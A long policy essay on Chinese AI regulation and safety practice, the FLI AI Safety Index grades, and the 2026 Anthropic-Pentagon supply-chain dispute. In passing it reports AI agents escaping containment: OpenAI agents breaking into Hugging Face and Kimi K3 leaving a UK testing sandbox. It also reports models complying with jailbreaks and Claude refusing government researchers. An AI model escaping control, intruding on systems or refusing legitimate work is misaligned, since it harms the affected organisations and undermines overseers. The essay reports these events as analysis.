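Step 3, that rivals are less constrained, could be true of the party-state but not of the companies it governs. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete a visitor's facial data after he sued over its face-scanning gates. By then Chinese police were scanning faces on a far larger scale, and nobody could realistically sue them.

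### The rules for companies

The main binding rules are the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion, as nearly any chatbot could, the developer must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the developer tests its own model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which may run further tests before the national office approves the launch. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

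The national standard that sets out the tests is legally only a recommendation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that regulators use it to judge whether a company has met the binding rules, so companies treat it as compulsory. The 2024 version lists 31 risks. Content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the political system, comes first, followed by discrimination, breaches of commercial rules and violations of personal rights. A developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted questions have to cover China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by training the model to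 refuse all questions about politics.

Regulators have added more specific rules since then.

| Rules | What a developer must do | What they mainly guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (August 2023) | Assess and register a service before public launch | Political dissent, as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy |
| Labelling measures (September 2025) | Mark AI-generated content with visible labels and hidden data | Deception and untraceable content |
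| Ethics review measures (April 2026) | Set up a committee to review projects in advance | Unethical research of many kinds |
| Measures on human-like AI services (July 2026) | Keep AI partners away from minors, among other duties | Emotional dependence and harm to children |

China has banned AI partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore that follows Chinese AI policy. China's rules on humanlike AI seem to have had an immediate effect. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the humanlike agents that users could customise. The ban on AI partners for minors deals with a harm that has also led to lawsuits against American developers, and it has little to do with protecting the Communist Party.

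Penalties under Chinese AI and data law run up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of turnover, and officials can suspend a service, remove it from app stores or prosecute the people responsible. The party-state can also act with little basis in law. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, ten days after its founder Jack Ma criticised them in a speech. Every AI executive in China must have noticed. On that evidence, Schmidt was already wrong in 2021 to suggest that regulation did not hold Chinese companies back.

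Critics of the move-first argument have emphasized this strictness. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, a newsletter essay about the 2023 draft measures, cites a New York Times column that called the draft far more restrictive than anything the United States or Europe was considering. The final version was looser and exempts companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally, for example to help build the next one, without registering it. Nonzero acknowledged that Beijing might want to control research centrally rather than slow it down.

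### Catastrophic risk

The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that no binding national rule or national standard in China explicitly addressed frontier risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI but does not specify the risks, and its rules do not apply to DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang province or to Z.ai, another leading developer, in Beijing. A draft standard in Shanghai lists self-replication, deception, and biological and chemical weapons as dangers, but under it developers would evaluate only whether a model would help with cyberattacks.

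TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has revised it each year. The second version recommended regular safety tests and covered the loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, pointed out that the framework was not binding but might show which standards, and possibly regulations, would come next.

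TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, warns in its preface that AI is starting to improve itself and that the speed and direction of its development may go beyond what people can foresee and control. Anthropic and OpenAI have lately voiced the same worry. Yet the committee calls innovation and development the first priority in its opening principles, and the framework still consists of recommendations.

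The rules on AI agents are closer to a legal duty. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), three Chinese agencies issued a policy in May that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's finding a few weeks later, unless the policy only sets a direction and carries no penalties of its own. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world. If the standard takes effect and includes real tests, much of the case that China neglects catastrophic risk will be out of date.

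How much China's leaders care about AI risk is uncertain. Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubts that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in 2025 that AGI might escape human control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the government debates AI less eagerly than it did a few years ago and prefers annual frameworks to new binding law.

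Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) similarly reports from the Shanghai conference that Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content, and that the leading laboratories mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research goal. Several people told the society that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving the laboratories less computing power for testing. They have an interest in saying so because they want the restrictions lifted, but safety work does compete with other work for computing power, and OpenAI's superalignment team lost out in this way at a company with far more of it.

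Voluntary promises have added little constraint so far. Seventeen Chinese companies have made safety commitments through an industry alliance, according to the state-owned newspaper China Daily. In 2025, an association that China presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes adopted these commitments and extended them slightly, but DeepSeek did not sign the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Some Chinese developers also signed the international commitments agreed in Seoul in 2024, which include a promise to publish a safety framework. AI Frontiers found that none of them had published one and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

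The most serious Chinese framework for managing frontier risks comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, which published it with Concordia AI in 2025 along with results from its own tests of models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a think tank under the industry ministry has since added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how companies can register for the think tank's assessments. China therefore has the expertise to test for catastrophic risks, but its developers can mostly choose whether to use it.

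### What the laboratories do

Anthropic argues in its policy paper that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions than American ones. Among other evidence, it says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed testing whether its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These figures cover only what laboratories made public, so they leave out any testing reported only to the regulator. Chinese companies have more reason than American ones to report to officials rather than to the public.

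Still, it would be generous to assume that Chinese developers do extensive safety testing in private. The Future of Life Institute reviewed the documents for newer models and found no tests for dangerous capabilities in those for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai did report that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on a test of finding flaws in real software, but it presented the score as an achievement rather than as part of a risk assessment. American developers publish similar scores and sometimes explain what they have done in response.

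The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 and several American models with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls against China, so it is not neutral. But a slight bias in the choice of requests could not explain such a large gap.

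CAISI measured only whether the models' refusals survived one kind of attack, and a different attack might well have produced a different gap. R1-0528 also dates from May 2025 and is no longer DeepSeek's best model. Compliance matters more as models become capable enough to help, so a newer finding about Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, is more worrying. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Kimi failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did, though it gives no figures.

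Chinese evaluators have reached compatible conclusions, which is some reassurance that the Americans are not inventing the problem. The think tank that ranked loss of control as a lower priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in hacking. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes Concordia's own monitoring of 15 developers, including American and Chinese ones. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists the headline result for early 2026, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. That result covers the field as a whole, and the escapes of American developers' agents over the summer are consistent with it.

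Unlike the leading American laboratories, Chinese laboratories release many of their best models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters. Users can remove the safeguards, and neither the developer nor the party-state can recall a model after its release. China's registration rules govern public services inside China, so they do not cover a criminal abroad who runs a Chinese model on his own computers. The regulator could presumably stop such releases, but Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see the risk as unacceptable.

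Openness has benefits too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, The Standard reports. But Chinese models, like American ones, can evidently escape containment. In August researchers found that Kimi K3, which anyone can download, had got out of a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body.

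Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows how mixed the evidence has become. In August, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that Chinese laboratories were pressing ahead with hacking abilities while some American ones slowed their releases. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and presented the new model as a tool for defenders. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company temporarily withheld the model's weights because of the hacking risk. This was a more limited version of the step Anthropic took with Mythos Preview, and no published Chinese rule required it. In October, Concordia reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Moonshot was curbing Kimi's use for cyberattacks.

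### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of American and Chinese developers is the Future of Life Institute's index, the source of the complaint about weakened American pledges. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0.

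| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
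| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one. Nationality is a poor guide to any single company's score. Z.ai and Alibaba, each with a D-, finished above Elon Musk's xAI, and the three failing companies come from three continents. The American companies' scores span about two points, twice the gap between the American average (1.78) and the Chinese one (0.74). But a supporter of step 3 can fairly reply that nationality is a rather good guide to which companies score highest, since every Chinese company scored below four of the five American ones.

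Part of the gap reflects what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it cannot verify their claims. Of the Chinese developers, only Z.ai answered the survey. Half of the ten information-sharing indicators concern whether a company has joined or endorsed particular schemes, including those of the G7 and the European Union, which a Chinese firm has less reason to join. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. In the "current harms" domain, which relies more on how models behave in tests, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, close to the C that OpenAI and Google received and well above Meta's grade. But DeepSeek did badly even in this domain, so differences in disclosure cannot explain the whole gap.

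To make the comparison fairer, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law, but it did little to change their views. They thought the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba reflected China's regulations rather than the companies' own initiative, and one called leaving existential safety to the government "complete passivity". That criticism assumes that a company should do more than the law requires, as American developers say they do. Where the state claims the decision for itself, a company can do exactly as it is told and still look negligent by this standard. It is actually negligent only if the state requires too little, and so far China does require too little on catastrophic risk.

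The institute also campaigns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence, and another is whether it completed the institute's own survey. The institute's chair, Tegmark, opposes the move-first argument, and a finding that only Chinese laboratories are reckless would not help his case. These interests probably lowered everyone's grades more than they changed the order, because the panel rather than the staff did the grading and still put three American-owned laboratories at the top. The timing matters more, because the panel saw no evidence from after 3 June and so did not consider the Hugging Face attack, the American training pauses or Z.ai's delay.

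### What limits the party-state

Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, the press cannot campaign against it, and voters cannot remove it. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A Chinese developer that objected to a police or military request would have few of the options Google's staff had when they opposed Project Maven.

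Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, is the best-documented case of what this permits. From about 2016, police there fed data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits into a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' app and reported in 2019 that it flagged people for things as ordinary as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. According to leaked police documents that journalists published later that year, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training". The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detentions in the region might amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing rejects this and says the camps provide vocational training to prevent terrorism.

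Much of that platform was fairly simple software that matched records against rules, and it still needed many police officers to act on the results. This both weakens and supports proponents' use of the case. The party-state did not need frontier AI to repress people on a huge scale, so keeping frontier AI from it would not have prevented the repression in Xinjiang. But better AI might, as Anthropic fears, remove the need for those officers, who were a large part of the cost.

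The Chinese government censors chatbots partly through the companies that make them. A developer has to pass the political tests before it can launch, so it trains its model to avoid forbidden subjects. This rule constrains the company, but it also extends the government's power, because the state gets censorship in every chatbot without having to build it. Soon after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, many users abroad found that it would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

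Anthropic says the People's Liberation Army already buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. US officials have also accused Alibaba and Z.ai of helping the army, which both companies deny. This evidence supports step 3 less than it may seem to, because American developers sell to the Pentagon too. The main difference is that companies, courts and newspapers in China could do much less about a military use they thought was wrong.

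Public anger evidently places some limits on the party-state. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou stopped 1,317 bank customers from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings by turning their Covid-19 health-app codes red, as if they were infectious. The story caused an outcry online, even in state media, and the party punished five officials. That November, protests against lockdowns spread across many cities, and the government abandoned its zero-Covid policy within weeks. But the Zhengzhou customers had no right they could enforce, and they depended on the party deciding that its local officials had embarrassed it. Nonzero argued that the leadership's fear of disorder leads it to restrict what companies release, but also to develop AI as an instrument of social control.

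### Whether repression at home means danger abroad

Step 3 is meant to frighten people outside China, and an obvious objection to citing Xinjiang is that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people. An authoritarian government may jail its critics without attacking other countries, and democracies sometimes start wars, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government. An American who agrees has reason to sympathize with them, but the self-interested version of the argument depends on Americans having a reason to fear for themselves.

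China's conduct abroad offers some evidence of how it might use powerful AI. A 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan if peaceful unification becomes impossible. In 2023 the Hong Kong police offered bounties of HK$1 million each for eight activists living overseas, so some of China's repression already crosses borders. Anthropic says China hacks foreign companies and governments and sells surveillance technology that helps other autocrats stifle dissent. In November 2025 the company reported that hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. China denies hacking of this kind, and the United States also hacks and spies abroad. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. People in Taiwan and dissidents in exile have good reason to fear a stronger China, but the evidence that it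 would use overwhelming power to dominate a country such as Brazil is much weaker.

The better reply is about constraints, because nobody knows what a Chinese leader with a decisive strategic advantage would want. Xinjiang shows that no court, newspaper or opposition party could stop a policy on that scale once the leadership had chosen it. They would be no more able to stop a reckless policy towards foreigners, who have even less say in Beijing than Uyghurs do.

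In a 2012 study of international conflicts since the Second World War, Jessica Weeks found that military regimes and dictators whom nobody could hold to account started conflicts more often than democracies did. Civilian regimes in which a party elite could remove the leader were about as cautious as democracies. This suggests that proponents put too much weight on whether a state is an autocracy and too little on the leader's position within the party. China has since weakened the constraints on its leader. It abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022. Weeks's cases do not include a state that could defeat every rival. Fear of losing a war is part of what restrains a party elite, and it would largely disappear in such a state, as it would in a democracy with the same power.

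The objection has less force against the moral version of the argument, which is about what is good for the world. China's 1.4 billion people are about a sixth of the world's population, so repression there matters even if it never affects anyone else. But defenders of this version still have to explain how an American lead would help people in China. A family in Kashgar gains nothing from a San Francisco laboratory building a powerful model first if the police in Xinjiang have an equally useful one a year later.

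## Whether the US government makes its companies more trustworthy

Step 3 also includes the claim that American companies have to answer to the law, the courts and elected officials. Officials do sometimes restrain American AI companies. Two state attorneys general helped keep OpenAI under its nonprofit's control, and one of them is now suing the company. But when the government is the customer, much depends on what it asks a company to do and whether anything stops it from asking for too much.

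A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this. It fits step 3 badly, because the company wanted to keep two limits on the use of its models and the elected government wanted to remove them.

### The contract and the ultimatum

The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning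 weapons that fire without human involvement.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own. That second objection could stop applying as models improve.

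Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company three days to drop its limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. As Lin later pointed out, the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

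Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. The formal papers followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

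### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin issued an injunction on 26 March against one designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. Its judges, quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war, as the United States was then fighting Iran.

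In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled almost entirely for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law Congress wrote to deal with hostile saboteurs. The whole official justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Its main charge was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped this charge during the case because Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. When Lin asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

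On 3 September, the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) recorded that the Pentagon still classed Anthropic as a risk to the defence industry. Lin's ruling covered only one of the designations, so this was not necessarily defiance of the court. The Pentagon was also replacing Claude with other models, a move that Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described as fast-tracked.

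The appeals court then upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The results differ partly because the laws do.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
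| Final ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful (25 September) |
| Position in early December 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the second law does not require malice and that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable. The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the same incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin had considered. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had promptly helped fix the problem.

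The majority had a serious worry, though, that a model trained by its developer to refuse certain requests might refuse one in the middle of a battle, which a contract clause could not do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, telling the lawyers in May that "the model is still unpredictable". But every other company's model is unpredictable too, and the government had conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, so unpredictability cannot explain why the government blacklisted only Anthropic.

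The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. The majority in Washington thought it acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Lin's reading fits the record better. Michael complained in his own memorandum of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Anthropic had worked under the same two limits for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling it a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that a supplier who enforces its limits in an "honest and upfront" way is not a supply-chain risk under the law, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain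 risk* (2026) reports.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly important legal question (both reported by Foretek, 2026, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

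By then other parts of the government were using Anthropic's newest models. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported on 1 December that approved government cybersecurity teams could now use Claude Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud service for US agencies. By their own count, organisations in an earlier pilot had found at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. The two policies do not strictly contradict each other, because a model can be good at finding software flaws but unsuitable for combat. They are much harder to reconcile with Hegseth's original ban, which treated any dealings with the company as a threat.

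### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Trump and Hegseth both appealed to democracy. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him. No army would want to ask a company for permission during an attack, but Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

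Alex Karp has defended a broader version of this view for years. He is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and police. In a 2019 article in the Washington Post, he wrote that technology executives should not be making policy. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with Nicholas Zamiska, he argues that Silicon Valley owes much of its success to the American state and that its engineers have a duty to help defend the country. Palantir would profit if other companies accepted that duty, because its military products run on their models. But Karp has also set limits himself. When a reporter asked him in 2017 about Trump's talk of a register of Muslims, he said Palantir would not build one.

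Surveillance is the hardest case for the government's principle. Under a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, American agencies need a warrant to demand a person's location history from a phone company, but they have been buying similar data from commercial brokers without one. An agency could buy the location records of everyone who attended a protest against the president, then use an AI model to identify them all, map their friends and find something in each person's past that prosecutors could use. Every step might be lawful. Until recently, such a project would have needed so many analysts that it was hardly worth trying, so Congress had little reason to forbid it.

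Under the government's principle, the company must help, and anyone who objects should vote for different leaders. But voters can't punish leaders for a programme they don't know about. From 2006 a secret court allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the documents in 2013. Two years later an appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme. Until then, it had counted as lawful because the government's lawyers had persuaded the secret court to accept it. A supplier may be one of the few parties outside the government that know about such a programme, and it can at least slow the work down by refusing to do it.

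The company's principle also has hard cases. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea so that its naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. He declined because he feared the attack would escalate the war. Right or wrong, one businessman decided whether an ally's military operation could go ahead. A supplier might also refuse to let its AI control a ship's defences against a swarm of missiles, even when no human could react fast enough to save the crew.

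Anthropic's refusal was less troubling than Musk's because the company stated its limits before the Pentagon signed anything. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if those limits were unacceptable. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, as Lin stressed, so Anthropic could only withhold its own product, not veto military policy.

That answer holds only if there are other suppliers. If one American company built AI far beyond everyone else's, which is roughly what step 6 recommends, Hegseth's complaint that a company's refusal gives it "veto power" would become accurate. If the government could override the company, it would hold the same power, and nobody would be left to refuse it. A long lead would therefore make both principles harder to rely on, and the limits Congress had placed on both the company and the government would matter much more.

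### What rivals did

Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's promised safeguards "safety theater". Sam Altman admitted within days that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Google reportedly signed a similar agreement for classified work in April, although hundreds of its employees had asked it not to. In 2018, a staff protest had led Google to let its Project Maven contract lapse.

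OpenAI now says that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits largely overlap with the two for which the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's may be weaker in practice, because they let the government decide what counts as surveillance or as directing a weapon. If they are not, the Pentagon apparently accepted such limits from a supplier that did not criticise it in public, which would support Lin's finding of retaliation. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the full contracts.

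According to the Clearinghouse record, employees of OpenAI and Google filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic. But one company's refusal constrains the Pentagon only if other suppliers also refuse, and it got what it wanted from the next company. The dispute publicized Anthropic's limits but did little to stop anyone from using AI in the ways Anthropic objected to.

### What Anthropic was willing to do

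Critics of military AI object that Anthropic's two limits are narrow. One protects only Americans, and the company's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse intelligence on foreigners. Amodei said in his public refusal that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. Michael's memorandum accused Anthropic's leaders of questioning how the military had used Claude in one operation, but Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. This helped Anthropic in court, but it won't reassure anyone who thinks a careful company should sometimes object.

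The most serious accusation is that Claude helped select a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, as a target. A missile hit the school on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban and the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran. By Iranian counts, it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Some critics came to this conclusion after American newspapers reported that the military was using Claude in the campaign through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps analysts find and rank targets.

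The public evidence does not establish that. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry held American forces responsible and blamed outdated intelligence that still listed the school as part of a neighbouring naval base. A system that ranks targets could have passed on such an error or made it harder to notice, but this is a guess based on Claude's general role in the campaign. Nobody has published records showing what, if anything, Claude did with that target.

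Even if someone proved the link, the strike would probably not have broken either of Anthropic's rules, provided a person approved it. Anthropic might never find out, because, as Lin accepted, it cannot see what military users ask Claude or how they use it. The charge that Anthropic could sabotage an operation failed for that reason, but the company also could not tell whether the Pentagon was following the two rules. They were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

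This dispute offers someone in Nairobi or São Paulo little reassurance about an American lead. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about using Claude to spy on Americans, but they had already agreed that it could help spy on people from other countries.

### Amodei's rule and who would enforce it

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published a month before the ultimatum, Amodei proposed the general rule that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. On that basis, he ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He thought autonomous weapons were harder to judge, because democracies might need them to defend themselves.

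The rule explains why Anthropic can sell software to the military and still turn down some work, but it is hard to apply. Democracies and autocracies both build drones, hack their enemies and spy on foreigners, so the rule must be about power that a government could turn on its own people. Even then, officials can always say that their surveillance is different because elected leaders ordered it.

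Anthropic tried to enforce the rule itself and lost its Pentagon business. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it at any time. The White House accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary and covers the companies' internal controls.

Congress is better placed than any of them to set limits. It is elected, so Hegseth's objection to unelected executives would not apply, and its limits could bind every supplier and every agency. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, and that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". But Congress has been slow even on the simpler question of purchased data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying records that they would otherwise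 need a warrant to get, and the Senate never voted on it.

Congress had also already decided part of the dispute, and its members are among the elected officials Hegseth wanted to leave such decisions to. In 2010 it let the secretary of defence exclude suppliers who might sabotage sensitive systems, subject to conditions. Lin found that Hegseth ignored several of those conditions, and that nothing in the law let him order contractors to boycott a company.

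### How far the courts distinguish the United States from China

Anthropic won an injunction against the president's order 17 days after suing, and the government had to hand over its internal justification for a judge to examine. Former judges, retired military officers and Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting the company. Amodei kept his job and continued to criticise the government. Ant Group lost its stock-market listing soon after Jack Ma criticised Chinese regulators, whereas Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 while it was still suing the Pentagon.

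A Chinese developer that refused the People's Liberation Army could not expect anything similar, so proponents of step 3 are right that American institutions give a company real room to refuse. But that room came from independent judges and free speech, not from the goodwill of an elected government. The government threatened to compel Anthropic to work for the military and then tried to cut it off from much of its business. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. A smaller company might have given in before any judge heard its case.

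The courts were also weakest on national security. The judges in Washington cited the war when they refused to suspend the designation in April, and in September they resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because security was at stake. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the decision may let the government use a law usually aimed at hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions get in its way. If that ruling stands, a developer thinking of refusing a Pentagon request will have to consider that it could be blacklisted. Accepting the move-first argument would make this problem worse, because nearly all advanced AI would then count as a matter of national security.

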